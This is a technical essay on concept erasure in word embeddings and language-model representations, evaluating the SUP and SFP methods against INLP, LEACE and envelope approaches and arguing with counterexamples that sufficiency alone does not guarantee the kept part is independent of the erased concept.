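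Slicing on soft labels can go wrong, for example when the two classes are N(0, 1) and N(0, 9). A perfectly fitted logistic classifier gives a constant output for these classes, which leaves nothing to slice. A classifier fitted to a finite sample instead has a small random weight vector w, and SUP slices along w. The slice averages then account for nearly all the variance in that direction, so the whitened eigenvalue is close to 1. It would be just as close to 1 if the classifier were trained on shuffled labels. An eigenvalue computed from soft labels therefore doesn't measure how far apart the classes are, as one computed from the original labels does (4/7 in the earlier two-class example).

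SUP can still find more than one direction when the linearity condition fails, because the slice averages then follow a curve as the score rises. Some of the extra directions may be useful. Suppose the two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, and w is slightly wrong because the classifier had too little data. The two leading directions then span a plane that contains the correct one. But a curve can also come from features that vary nonlinearly with the score and have no other connection to the concept, and sampling noise adds more directions.

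### Word vectors

GloVe, a collection of word vectors from 2014, assigns each English word a fixed list of 300 numbers. Shi and colleagues scored each word by the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". They labelled the 9,000 highest-scoring words male and the 9,000 lowest-scoring words female, and fitted SUP to these labels.

The most informative test comes from Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). It uses the 2,500 most male and 2,500 most female words, ranked by their original he–she score. It trains a support vector machine (SVM) on 1,000 of these words and measures how accurately it classifies the other 4,000 from their edited vectors. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. Gonen and Goldberg used a kernel that allows curved boundaries. Shi and colleagues don't state which kernel they used, and neither do Ding, Yu and colleagues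 (2021), whose *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* is the source of most of the figures SUP is compared with.

The SVM's accuracy was 99.8% on the original vectors, 85.5% after the causal method of Ding and colleagues, 81.6% after INLP and 72.5% after SUP. SUP clearly did best but fell far short of full erasure. Its result was 22 percentage points above guessing, which chance cannot explain, since the standard error with 4,000 test words is about 0.7 points. The test was also fairly lenient, because the SVM had only 1,000 training words and SUP had probably been fitted on most of the test words, which are extremes of the same he–she score that supplied its labels.

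Another method in the comparison, hard debiasing, removes a gender direction built from pairs such as "he" and "she". It reduces the average he–she score from 0.0375 to 0.0007. The labels in the SVM test depend only on that score, so the he–she direction is a sufficient subspace for them. Yet the SVM's accuracy was still 90.7% after hard debiasing, which seems to conflict with Theorem 6.1.

Other tests gave better results. When Shi and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups, the groups matched the gender labels 100% of the time before SUP and 52% after. Clustering uses no labels and follows the largest variation, so it can score near chance even when a trained classifier scores 72.5%. A word's original gender score also still correlated with the share of male words among its 100 nearest neighbours, though for names of professions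 the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.65.

The Word Embedding Association Test compares average similarities between short word lists, such as career words and male names. SUP reduced the effect size from 1.91 to 0.57 for career and family words, and from 0.70 to 0.12 for pleasant and unpleasant words. Neither remaining effect was statistically significant, but a test on lists this short can easily miss a moderate effect. In a sentence version of the test on BERT, SUP reduced the average effect size from 0.62 to 0.22 for gender and from 0.62 to 0.43 for race. INLP did slightly better on gender, at 0.20, but did not help on race.

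SUP did little harm to the word vectors' other uses. On seven of eight standard tests, the similarity between vectors agreed better with human judgments after the edit than before.

### Predictions from BERT

Shi and colleagues asked whether a classifier trained on BERT's edited representations treats groups equally. In BIOS, a data set of biographies, the task is to predict one of 28 occupations, and the concept is gender. In MOJI, a data set of tweets, the task is to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the concept is whether it is written in African American or Standard American English. The measure is the true-positive gap. For each task label, this is the difference between the two groups in the share of cases that the classifier gets right. The differences are combined as a root mean square, in percentage points.

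| Method | BIOS accuracy (%) | MOJI accuracy (%) | BIOS gap | MOJI gap | BIOS time (s) | MOJI time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 79.1 | 71.6 | 14.5 | 31.0 | – | – |
| INLP | 71.9 | 62.2 | 9.9 | 15.8 | 271 | 1,003 |
| R-LACE | 76.9 | 72.2 | 13.2 | 15.4 | 4,312 | 2,456 |
| FaRM, a neural-network method | 55.0 | 63.5 | 7.9 | 14.0 | 6,723 | 4,162 |
| Kernel erasure, polynomial | 79.9 | 72.9 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 3,914 | 8,861 |
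| Kernel erasure, radial | 60.7 | 74.1 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 3,487 | 5,496 |
| SUP | 76.4 | 69.1 | 12.7 | 10.5 | 6.76 | 33.04 |

On BIOS, SUP narrowed the fairness gap by 1.8 points and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. INLP and R-LACE narrowed the gap by about 0.6 points for each point of accuracy lost, almost the same rate as SUP, so SUP's main advantage there is speed. It took less than 7 seconds without a graphics card, 40 times faster than INLP. The MOJI result is much stronger. SUP reached the smallest gap of any method and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, although R-LACE halved the gap without lowering accuracy.

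SUP also worked with a concept that has no simple categories. Shi and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic or not, and represented the concept as a list of 50 numbers recording how often sensitive words such as "gay" or "black" appear. SUP slices these numbers directly, so the soft-label problem doesn't arise. A measure of the differences between groups fell from 7.34 to 5.95, while the classifier's area under the curve, which measures how well it ranks toxic comments above others, fell only from 95.5 to 95.0.

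None of these three experiments included a probe for the concept. A true-positive gap reflects one classifier's mistakes on one task, so it can shrink while gender or dialect remains easy to recover from the vectors. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero.

Full erasure and a zero gap can even be incompatible. In the MOJI training data, 80% of the tweets in African American English are happy, and 80% of those in Standard American English are sad. Suppose a classifier's predictions are independent of dialect, so that it calls the same share of each group's tweets happy. For the gap to be zero, the groups must also have the same true-positive rate t and the same false-positive rate f. Then

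0.8t + 0.2f = 0.2t + 0.8f,

which forces t = f. Such a classifier calls a sad tweet happy exactly as often as a happy one. In a population with this mix, any useful classifier trained on a fully erased representation would therefore have a gap. The fall from 31.0 to 10.5 is good news for fairness, but it is weak evidence about erasure.

The choice of q raises a similar problem. Shi and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, and in their MOJI experiments accuracy and the gap both fall as q rises. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), which studies erasure in BERT and two larger models, likewise treats the number of removed directions as a setting that trades fairness against accuracy. Choosing the number this way is sensible for a practitioner, but the number that gives the best trade-off may well be smaller than full erasure needs.

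### When the concept and the task share directions

SUP removes the concept's directions without regard to the task. Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, developed SFP to control how much this harms prediction. They take the central subspaces for the concept Z and the task label Y, and separate the task directions shared with the concept from the rest.

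For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal coordinates, let the concept be present when X₁ is positive, and let

Y = X₁ + X₂².

The task's central subspace is the whole plane, which includes the X₁ direction that the concept depends on. Removing X₁ erases the concept completely and leaves X₂, which accounts for two thirds of the variance of Y. Restoring X₁ makes both Y and the concept perfectly predictable. No projection can avoid this tradeoff, because Y and the concept both depend on X₁.

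SFP offers intermediate points when there are several shared directions. It first estimates a matrix M_Y for the task and a matrix M_Z for the concept, using SIR, SAVE or a similar method. It takes the leading eigenvectors of a generalised eigenvalue problem based on the product M_YΣM_Z as the shared directions and uses the ladle estimator to choose their number, s. SFP then projects out the concept's directions and reruns dimension reduction on the result to find the remaining task directions. The final representation consists of these unshared directions plus the first m shared ones, where m runs from 0 to s. The user trains a model for each m and picks the fairest one that keeps, for instance, 95% of the original accuracy on validation data. Unlike SUP, SFP discards everything irrelevant to the chosen task, so its output isn't a general-purpose representation.

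The split is less clean when the task and concept directions are neither parallel nor perpendicular. If the task is changed to Y = X₁ + X₂, its only direction is (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees to the concept's direction, (1, 0). The two lines meet only at the origin, so by definition they share nothing, but removing X₁ still loses half the variance of Y. SFP's estimator departs from the definition and would count the task direction as shared, because M_YΣM_Z has rank one and its eigenvector is (1, 1). Together with X₂, which SFP has already kept, this direction spans the entire plane, so the concept is retained too.

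Shi and colleagues describe the trade-off in two theorems. Theorem 3.2 concerns the best possible predictor of Y from the representation with m shared directions. Its expected squared error is the irreducible noise plus

Δ(m) = E[Var(E[Y | X] | Ξ_m)],

where Ξ_m is that representation. Δ(m) never increases with m. This is true of any sequence of representations in which each contains the one before, since extra information cannot hurt an ideal predictor.

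Theorem 3.3 concerns distance covariance, a dependence measure that is zero in the population exactly when two variables are independent. Let g be the same ideal predictor, g′ an independent copy of it, and g₁ and g₀ independent draws of its output from the groups with Z = 1 and Z = 0. If a share π of the population has Z = 1, the theorem states that

dCov²(g, Z) = 2π(1 − π)(E|g₁ − g₀| − E|g − g′|),

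an identity that is exact when the two groups are equally large. It also states that the distance covariance is zero when m = 0, so that the predictor is then independent of the concept. Even as stated, this covers a single function of the representation, the best prediction of Y, and other functions of the same representation could still reveal the concept.

### SFP in simulations and on tabular data

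The main simulation used 5,000 observations with ten coordinates each. The concept and the task each depended on eight directions, six of them shared. As one would expect, when SFP restored the shared directions one at a time, the prediction error fell, and both the difference in error between the groups and the distance between their distributions grew. The simulation doesn't test erasure cleanly, though, because it also shifted one group's vectors by an exponential function applied to each coordinate. This shift extends outside the eight concept directions, so projecting out those directions leaves a difference between the groups.

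Shi and colleagues then tried two standard tabular data sets. In Adult, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the concept is gender. In Bank, the task is to predict whether a customer will open a deposit account, and the concept is whether the customer is over 25. Neither involves a language model. The parity gap in the table is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, and the distribution gap is the largest difference between their cumulative distributions. Both gaps are in percentage points, and the figures for the erasure methods are averages over 20 runs.

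| Method | Adult accuracy (%) | Adult parity gap | Adult distribution gap | Bank accuracy (%) | Bank parity gap | Bank distribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 84.90 | 17.37 | 35.12 | 91.17 | 6.72 | 26.28 |
| INLP | 68.27 | 4.16 | 8.58 | 70.13 | 0.93 | 10.44 |
| R-LACE | 72.79 | 5.24 | 7.45 | 72.51 | 1.02 | 8.98 |
| SUP | 70.53 | 4.33 | 8.16 | 70.82 | 0.96 | 10.63 |
| SFP | 76.88 | 3.78 | 10.52 | 89.66 | 0.51 | 10.57 |

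SFP kept the most accuracy and had the smallest parity gap on both data sets. The true-positive gaps of the four erasure methods were within half a point of each other. SUP and INLP performed similarly on every measure, as one might expect if both mostly remove the weights of linear classifiers.

In the standard versions of these data sets, about three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and nearly nine in ten Bank customers decline the deposit, so always guessing the more common answer would be roughly 75% and 88% accurate. SFP barely beats this baseline, and the other three methods fall well short of it, perhaps because of how their classifiers weighted the two outcomes. The small gaps are less impressive because the predictions contain so little information.

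The distribution gap measures how well gender can be guessed from the predicted probability alone. Among equal numbers of men and women, guessing with the best threshold is correct with probability (1 + gap)/2, which is 68% on Adult without erasure and 55% with SFP. A probe with access to the whole representation could do at least as well and might do much better, but the experiments didn't include one.

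Finally, Shi and colleagues deliberately violated their own assumption. They increased the number of coordinates to 30 and added the squared length of X to both the task and the score that determines the concept. Both then depend on all 30 directions, so the only sufficient subspace is the whole space. SFP estimated 28 shared directions. Restoring them one by one again reduced the prediction error and widened the difference between the groups, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the method still captures the trade-off when the assumption fails. It does, but it no longer guarantees erasure, which would require removing all 30 directions. They suggest using conditional-independence tests to detect such failures.

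SUP and SFP do not seem to have had successors in 2026. That year, Simai and colleagues presented an erasure method that trains a neural network with a penalty on dependence. They reviewed earlier linear and nonlinear approaches without mentioning SUP or SFP.

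## Does removing those directions make the rest independent of the concept?

In general it does not. Theorem 6.1, the guarantee behind SUP, is false as stated, and the theory of SFP contains the same mistake. Sufficiency means that the kept part adds no information about the concept for someone who already knows the removed part. But someone with only the kept part may be able to use it to guess the removed part, and from that the concept. The guarantee needs a second condition that rules this out.

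### The gap in the proof

Theorem 6.1 states that if X and Z are independent given the removed part QX, then the kept part (I − Q)X is independent of Z. Shi and colleagues prove this in a few lines of an appendix. From the assumption, they infer that "Z only depends on QX", and they conclude that removing QX leaves a vector independent of Z.

"Z only depends on QX" is true in the sense that once QX is known, the rest of X does not improve a prediction of Z. For the rest of X to be independent of Z, it must not predict Z at all, even when QX is unknown. This stronger condition can fail when the rest of X is statistically related to QX.

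The second half of the proof, which is about fairness, suggests where the error came from. There Shi and colleagues observe that the directions relevant to the task are at right angles to the kept directions, and infer that the two sets of coordinates are independent. This doesn't follow, because independence depends on how the data are distributed, not on the angle between the directions. Height and weight, for example, are correlated even though a scatter plot puts them on perpendicular axes.

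In SFP, the step appears in the proof of Theorem 3.3, where Shi and colleagues argue that the best prediction of the task label is independent of the concept when m = 0, before SFP restores any shared directions. They set the two groups' predictions equal, which makes the distance covariance zero. But this assumes what they needed to prove, that the predictions have the same distribution in both groups.

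Shi and colleagues' main simulation was unlikely to expose the problem. It starts from independent standard normal coordinates, so the kept and removed parts are already independent before it shifts one group. Their real data sets have correlated columns. They standardized these data, which gives every column the same variance but doesn't remove the correlations.

### A counterexample

Let X₁ and X₂ be standard normal with correlation 0.8, and let the concept be present (Z = 1) when X₁ is positive. X₁ determines Z, so the X₁ axis is a sufficient subspace, and it is also the central subspace. Projecting it out leaves X₂. All the assumptions of Theorem 6.1 hold, including weak linearity.

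Now guess that the concept is present whenever X₂ is positive. Two standard normal variables with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

which for ρ = 0.8 is 79.5%. A constant guess is right 50% of the time, so X₂ is far from independent of the concept.

X₂ does not meet even the weaker standard of linear erasure. It averages 0.64 when the concept is present and −0.64 when it is absent, whereas LEACE would have made those averages equal. The rule that reaches 79.5% accuracy is itself a linear probe.

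The same two coordinates give a counterexample to the claim about SFP. Let the task label Y be X₂ plus independent noise. The task depends on the X₂ axis and the concept on the X₁ axis, so they share no direction and the m = 0 representation is X₂. The best prediction of Y is then X₂. Under the theorem, the distance covariance between this prediction and the concept should be zero, but it is positive because the prediction's average differs by 1.28 between the groups.

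Small correlations add up in a long vector, so the other coordinates can predict the concept even if none has a correlation as high as 0.8 with X₁. Suppose X has 768 jointly normal coordinates, and the concept is again the sign of X₁. Let the other 767 be independent of each other, each with a correlation of only 0.03 with X₁. Any one of them predicts the concept with 51% accuracy, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. But their sum has a correlation of √(767 × 0.03²) ≈ 0.83 with X₁, and the sign of the sum predicts the concept with 81% accuracy.

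### The missing condition

Let U = B'X be the weighted sums from a sufficient subspace, and let V be whatever the edit keeps. If U and V are independent, then V is independent of the concept. The proof takes one line. For any set A of possible values of V,

P(V ∈ A | Z = z) = E[ P(V ∈ A | U, Z = z) | Z = z ] = E[ P(V ∈ A | U) | Z = z ] = P(V ∈ A).

The first equality averages over U. The second uses sufficiency, which implies that Z adds no information about V once U is known. The third uses the independence of U and V, which makes the inner probability the same for every value of U. The result does not depend on z, which is the definition of full erasure.

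The third equality fails in the counterexample because the probability that X₂ is positive rises with X₁, and X₁ is higher when the concept is present.

Statisticians have known this pair of conditions for years. *A Unified Scientific Basis for Inference* (2012) lists both for a response y and a predictor x: y is independent of Qx given Px, and Qx is independent of Px. P projects onto the informative directions and Q onto the rest, the reverse of SUP's notation. May and Moradi Rekabdarkolaee (2022) explain in *Dimension Reduction for Spatially Correlated Data* that the second condition stops the response from affecting Qx through the correlation between Qx and Px. *TEASE* (2026) likewise describes the uninformative part of a response vector as marginally independent of the predictors and conditionally independent of them given the informative part.

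Textbook sufficient dimension reduction doesn't require the second condition, because its users keep B'X and discard the rest. If B'X is sufficient, they lose no information about the outcome, however strongly the discarded part is correlated with it. In erasure, we remove B'X and keep the rest, so what matters most is whether the rest is independent of the concept.

### Projecting out ΣB instead of B

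When X is normally distributed, projecting out ΣB instead of B makes what remains independent of the concept. Two weighted sums a'X and b'X are then independent exactly when their covariance, a'Σb, is zero. If P is the projection onto the span of ΣB, the remainder V = (I − P)X has covariance (I − P)ΣB = 0 with B'X. V is therefore independent of B'X and, by the result above, of the concept. This removes as many directions as projecting out B does.

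In the counterexample B is (1, 0) and ΣB is (1, 0.8). The direction perpendicular to ΣB is (−0.8, 1), so the projection keeps the weighted sum

X₂ − 0.8X₁.

The erased representation has covariance 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 with X₁, and no probe of any kind can recover the concept from it. It includes X₁, the only coordinate on which the concept depends, to cancel the part of X₂ that X₁ predicts. This leaves the 36% of X₂'s variance that is unrelated to X₁.

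If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, then ΣB and B span the same subspace, and for normal data SUP's projection gives the result stated in Theorem 6.1.

For a concept that SIR can detect, ΣB is easy to find. SIR multiplies the differences between the class averages by Σ^(−1), and multiplying by Σ undoes this, so the directions to project out are those differences.

In the earlier two-class example, with averages of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a within-class correlation of 0.5, SIR correctly returned 2X₁ − X₂. Projecting out that direction keeps X₁ + 2X₂, which has averages of 1 and −1 and a within-class variance of 7, so a probe on it is right 65% of the time. Projecting out the difference between the averages, (1, 0), keeps X₂, which is standard normal in both classes, so no probe beats 50%. This second projection works even though X is not normal overall, because the classes are normal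 with the same covariance matrix and therefore have the same distribution once their averages are equal.

SUP projects out an estimate of B. A better estimate would not help here, because 65% remains even after projecting out the exact direction. Tan and colleagues' 2019 method avoided this mistake by using uncorrelated weighted sums.

LEACE avoids it too. In the first counterexample its formula reduces to

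r(x) = x − ΣB(B'ΣB)^(−1)B'(x − μ),

which subtracts from each coordinate whatever B'X predicts about it. It sends (X₁, X₂) to (0, X₂ − 0.8X₁), which contains the same information as the projection that removes ΣB. It also changes the vectors slightly less, by a mean squared distance of 1.64 instead of 1.78. So for normal data and a concept that shows up fully in the class averages, LEACE already achieves full erasure, and sufficient dimension reduction has nothing to add.

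Sufficient dimension reduction can improve on LEACE when the class averages are equal. Suppose the two correlated coordinates are the same as before, but the concept is present when |X₁| exceeds 1, which happens 32% of the time. Both coordinates now average zero in each class, so LEACE changes nothing, and a nonlinear probe recovers the concept perfectly. SAVE finds the X₁ direction, but projecting it out leaves X₂, from which the best probe is right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for a constant guess. Projecting out ΣB instead lowers the probe's accuracy to 68%.

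### Envelopes

Another way to repair SUP is to remove further directions along with B, until the removed and kept parts are uncorrelated. The smallest subspace that achieves this is the envelope. *Algorithms for Envelope Estimation II* (Cook, Forzani and Su, 2015) reports that Cook, Li and Chiaromonte developed envelopes in 2007 and 2010 to make regression estimates more precise by ignoring irrelevant variation. When there is a lot of irrelevant variation, the gain can equal that from thousands of extra observations.

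The definition starts from reducing subspaces. A subspace R reduces Σ if

Σ = P_R Σ P_R + Q_R Σ Q_R,

where P_R projects onto R and Q_R onto the directions perpendicular to it. The equation has no cross terms, so the two parts of X are uncorrelated. Equivalently, R is spanned by eigenvectors of Σ, the principal components of the data. The envelope is the intersection of all reducing subspaces that contain the directions of interest. In regression these are usually the coefficient vectors, and for erasure they are the central subspace. If X is normal, projecting out the envelope gives full erasure.

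The problem with the envelope is its size. When the eigenvalues of Σ are all different, the envelope is spanned by every eigenvector that is not perpendicular to the directions of interest. Jacobson and Kwon (2025) restate this 2023 result in *Envelope-Guided Regularization for Improved Prediction in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression*. In the counterexample, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2. The concept's direction, (1, 0), is perpendicular to neither, so the envelope is the whole plane and removing it leaves nothing.

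The same happens in higher dimensions. A direction picked without regard to Σ almost certainly has some component along each of Σ's 768 eigenvectors, so the envelope of that single direction is the entire space. By contrast, projecting out ΣB would remove one dimension.

Repeated eigenvalues make envelopes smaller, because every direction in the eigenspace of a repeated eigenvalue is an eigenvector. If ten eigenvalues are distinct and the other 758 are equal, the envelope of a generic direction has 11 dimensions, one for each of the ten and one for the shared value. But a covariance matrix estimated from data typically has no exact ties, as Cook and colleagues note, so the analyst would have to assume them.

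A concept can also happen to line up with a few principal components. Jacobson and Kwon give a toy example with ten components in which the response depends only on the tenth, whose standard deviation is a thousandth of the others'. The response's envelope is a single line. The example also shows that looking for a concept only among the components with the most variance can miss it.

For envelopes based on averages there is a standard estimator. Osumi, Okazaki and Kawano (2026), in *Groupwise Predictor Envelope Models for Multivariate Linear Regression*, give its form for a fixed dimension. Applied to a concept, it chooses the matrix G with orthonormal columns that minimises

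log |G' S_within G| + log |G' S^(−1) G|,

where S is the sample covariance matrix of X and S_within is the covariance matrix within the classes. Adding and subtracting log |G'SG| shows what this does. One part, log |G' S_within G| − log |G'SG|, is low when differences between the classes account for much of the variance of G'X. The other, log |G'SG| + log |G' S^(−1) G|, is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the span of G reduces S. The estimator therefore trades separation of the classes against correlation with what is left.

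The objective is not convex, so a search can stop at a local minimum. The analyst also has to choose the envelope's dimension. May and Moradi Rekabdarkolaee suggest the Bayesian information criterion for prediction and the Akaike criterion for a more cautious reduction. The Akaike criterion tends to choose larger envelopes, and for erasure an envelope that is too large is safer than one that is too small.

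### Uncorrelated is not enough

Both repairs make the kept part uncorrelated with B'X, but the corrected theorem requires independence. The two conditions are equivalent for normal data. Osumi and colleagues write both envelope conditions as covariances, which is legitimate because they assume normal predictors. *A Unified Scientific Basis for Inference* similarly notes that the pair of independence conditions matches an envelope model for normal data, but in general only if one weakens independence to a lack of correlation. That weakening does little harm in a linear regression, but it can undo the guarantee of erasure.

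Suppose that every text has a scale S, which is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and that its representation is S times a vector of 768 independent standard normal numbers. Let the concept be present when |X₁| exceeds 1, where X₁ is the representation's first coordinate. Σ is 5 times the identity, so B, ΣB and the envelope are all the X₁ axis. Removing X₁ leaves 767 coordinates that are uncorrelated with it, and their averages are zero whether or not the concept is present. Therefore, no linear probe on them can beat a constant guess under the convex losses of the LEACE theorem.

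But the length of the kept vector reveals the scale, S. The length is about 28 when S is 1 and about 83 when S is 3, and it rarely differs from those values by more than a few units. The concept is present in 32% of texts where S is 1 and 74% of texts where S is 3. Guessing "absent" for short vectors and "present" for long ones is therefore right 71% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "present".

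Removing more directions does not solve this, because a large value of any weighted sum of the coordinates makes a scale of 3, and therefore the concept, more likely. Only the projection that deletes everything achieves full erasure. A nonlinear edit that removes X₁ and then divides the remaining 767 coordinates by their length does much better. The result keeps their direction but not the scale, and it is fully independent of the concept.

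This representation has an elliptical distribution, so it satisfies the linearity condition for every B. That condition helps an estimator find the directions to remove, but it does not make what remains independent of what was removed. The normal distribution is the only elliptical distribution in which uncorrelated coordinates are independent.

Whether the leftover dependence matters depends partly on the concept. If the representation is the same but the concept is the sign of X₁ instead of its size, the kept coordinates still reveal the scale, but the scale gives no information about the sign, so removing X₁ fully erases the concept. Independence of the removed part U and the kept part V is therefore enough to guarantee erasure, but not necessary. Given sufficiency, the exact requirement is that P(V ∈ A | U), averaged over the texts in a class, is the same for every class. Using this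 weaker requirement means knowing how the concept depends on U, whereas independence of U and V guarantees erasure of any concept that depends on X only through U.

### Sufficiency can remove too much

Sufficiency isn't necessary either. Take two equally common classes of normally distributed vectors, both with mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates. In class A the variances of X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 4, and in class B they are 4 and 1. The logarithm of the ratio of the densities is

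(3/8)(X₂² − X₁²),

which no single weighted sum determines. The central subspace is the whole plane, so erasure by sufficient dimension reduction would delete the representation.

X₁ + X₂ is normal with mean 0 and variance 5 in both classes, so it is independent of the class and safe to keep on its own. The same is true of X₁ − X₂. But a probe given both can compare |X₁| with |X₂| and predict the class correctly 70% of the time.

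In a long vector, removing the central subspace could discard far more dimensions than erasure requires. Consider two normal classes in 768 dimensions with equal averages, and suppose the difference between their covariance matrices has 384 positive and 384 negative eigenvalues. The central subspace is again the whole space, so removing it leaves nothing. But balancing positive against negative directions gives a 384-dimensional subspace in which the two classes have exactly the same distribution. Projecting onto that subspace fully erases the concept and keeps half the dimensions.

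Finding such a subspace means comparing the class distributions of the kept part directly, which is a different search from sufficient dimension reduction. The erasure is also fragile, because someone who obtained the removed part from another source could combine it with the kept part to learn about the concept. If the kept part satisfied both conditions of the corrected theorem, it would add no information about the concept for someone who already had the removed part.

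### The gender direction in GloVe

The difference between sufficiency and independence could also explain why, in the GloVe experiments, an SVM still recovered the gender labels 90.7% of the time after hard debiasing. If sufficiency alone implied independence, accuracy should have fallen to about 50%.

The experiment by Ding and colleagues doesn't match the theorem exactly. They took the labels from each word's dot product with "he" minus "she" in the original vectors, but hard debiasing removes a slightly different direction. Gonen and Goldberg describe that direction as the leading principal component of the differences within ten gendered word pairs. Hard debiasing also leaves words such as "mother" and "brother" alone, since their gender is part of their meaning.

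Either difference could explain why about 2% of the average he–she score remains. But an SVM penalises large weights, so it probably could not make much use of such a faint signal. Gonen and Goldberg left inherently gendered words out of their test vocabulary, so the exempted words cannot be the explanation. On a different set of vectors, word2vec, their SVM's accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 88.9%.

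The more plausible explanation is that the other directions predict the removed one. Gonen and Goldberg point out that removing one direction hardly changes which words are close together. "Nurse" may no longer be nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier trained on the labels of some of these words can predict the labels of the others.

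*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), which introduced hard debiasing, aims to address both problems. It tries to make neutral words equally distant from "he" and "she", and to reduce the gender associations among the neutral words themselves. Removing a direction achieves the first aim almost by construction, and the SVM test measures how well it achieves the second.

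The relationship between the directions need not be very strong to produce such a high score, because the test uses only the most extreme words. If the word vectors are normally distributed and the 5,000 test words are the top and bottom 5% of a 50,000-word vocabulary, the best probe reaches 90.7% when the remaining 299 dimensions predict the gender score with a correlation of about 0.55, which explains 30% of its variance. An SVM trained on only 1,000 words will do worse than the best probe, so the true correlation is probably higher.

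SUP's accuracy of 72.5% on the same test is harder to interpret. Its logistic classifier may have found the wrong directions, or it may have found the right ones, but the coordinates left after removing them still predict them. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct. More labelled words would help only with the first problem.

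## Do language-model representations meet the conditions?

Language-model representations cannot meet the conditions exactly, because a model computes one fixed vector for each text, which rules out exact independence after almost any projection. The conditions could still hold closely enough to prevent practical probes from recovering the concept, and the evidence on this is mixed. Single coordinates of hidden states often look close to normally distributed, but the directions that models learn to use look less so, and normalisation layers make all the coordinates depend on one another.

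### When there is no central subspace

Sufficient dimension reduction estimates the central subspace, which does not always exist. Suppose the vectors are spread evenly around the unit circle and the concept is Z = X₁². The X₁ axis is sufficient because X₁ determines Z, and the X₂ axis is also sufficient because X₁² = 1 − X₂². The axes meet only at the origin, which gives no information about Z, so there is no central subspace. Projecting out X₁ leaves X₂, and a quadratic probe can recover Z exactly from X₂. Projecting out ΣB instead of B changes nothing, because X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated.

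A projection can still erase a coarser concept on the same circle. If Z records only whether |X₁| exceeds |X₂|, each axis is again sufficient, but the sum X₁ + X₂ is independent of Z. Each value of the sum comes from two points, (a, b) and (b, a), which belong to different classes.

On a filled disc, X₁ and X₂ could not both be sufficient unless the concept were independent of X. If X₁ is sufficient, the probability of the concept stays the same when a point moves with X₁ fixed, and the same holds for X₂. A series of these moves can connect any two points in a disc, so the probability must be the same everywhere. On the circle, the moves connect each point to at most three others, so the probability can vary.

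Cook showed in 1998 that the central subspace exists if X has a density and its support, the region where the density is positive, is convex. Portier and Delyon (2011), in *Test function*, replace convexity with the weaker requirement that the boundary of the support has zero volume, but this does not guarantee that the central subspace exists. Suppose the vectors come from two discs of radius 1, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and the concept is which disc a vector came from. The boundaries have zero area, but X₁ and X₂ each identify the disc on their own, so there is no central subspace. A concept that splits representations into well-separated clusters could cause the same problem. In this example, projecting out the line between the two centres solves it by making the classes identical.

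Nagler, Claeskens and Gijbels (2025), in *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models*, consider the lack of a central subspace a conceptual difficulty with "only minor relevance in practice", since some sufficient subspace always exists. That is reasonable for regression, where any sufficient subspace is enough. But erasing one sufficient subspace may leave another in the part of the representation that is kept.

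For some kinds of data, the central subspace may not exist. *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction of compositional data* (Park, Park and Ahn, 2025) proves this for lists of proportions that sum to one, such as the shares of different bacteria in a gut sample. Each proportion equals one minus the sum of the others, so deleting any one coordinate loses no information, and the remaining coordinates span a sufficient subspace. The intersection of all these subspaces is the origin, which is sufficient only if the outcome does not depend on the proportions. The central subspace therefore exists only in that case.

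### Vectors of fixed length

Layer normalisation, a standard component of language models, imposes similar constraints. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes it as two steps. The first subtracts the coordinates' average from each coordinate, so that they sum to zero. The second rescales the result to length √p, so that the squares of the coordinates sum to p. RMSNorm, the variant that most newer models use, skips the first step.

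The constraint that a representation's coordinates sum to zero rules out a central subspace, just as a sum of one does in compositional data. This does little harm if the analyst removes only directions whose coordinates also sum to zero. The representation's fixed length is a bigger problem because it relates the coordinates nonlinearly.

With p = 768, every vector has a squared length of 768. Suppose the concept depends on the component along one direction, which is 2 in one class and 6 in the other. Projecting out that direction leaves squared lengths of 768 − 4 = 764 and 768 − 36 = 732. If the kept part points in all remaining directions equally often, its average is zero in both classes, and no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. But a quadratic probe that sums the squares of the kept coordinates separates the classes perfectly. As on the circle, the removed direction and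 the kept directions are each sufficient on their own.

If the 768 coordinates were independent standard normals, the squared length of the kept part would have a standard deviation of about 39 and would be independent of the score.

The remaining length depends on the size of the removed part but not its direction, so how well it distinguishes the classes depends on where they lie. For example, scores of −4 and 4 both leave a squared length of 752, so the length would not distinguish them.

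Rescaling every kept vector to the same length removes this leak, and in the example with scores of 2 and 6 it gives full erasure. But rescaling is nonlinear and can undo linear erasure. If the two classes have the same nonzero average before rescaling, stretching the shorter vectors by 2% more than the longer ones makes the averages differ. The analyst would need to check the averages again after rescaling.

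The vectors lie on a sphere only between the normalisation step and the gain, a set of learned weights that multiply the coordinates. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gain turns the sphere into an ellipsoid unless all its weights have the same absolute value. On an ellipsoid, a vector's length alone no longer reveals the score. But the equation of the ellipsoid is quadratic in the score, so someone who knows the gain can still narrow the score down to at most two values. Dividing out the gain first, then erasing and rescaling, would prevent this.

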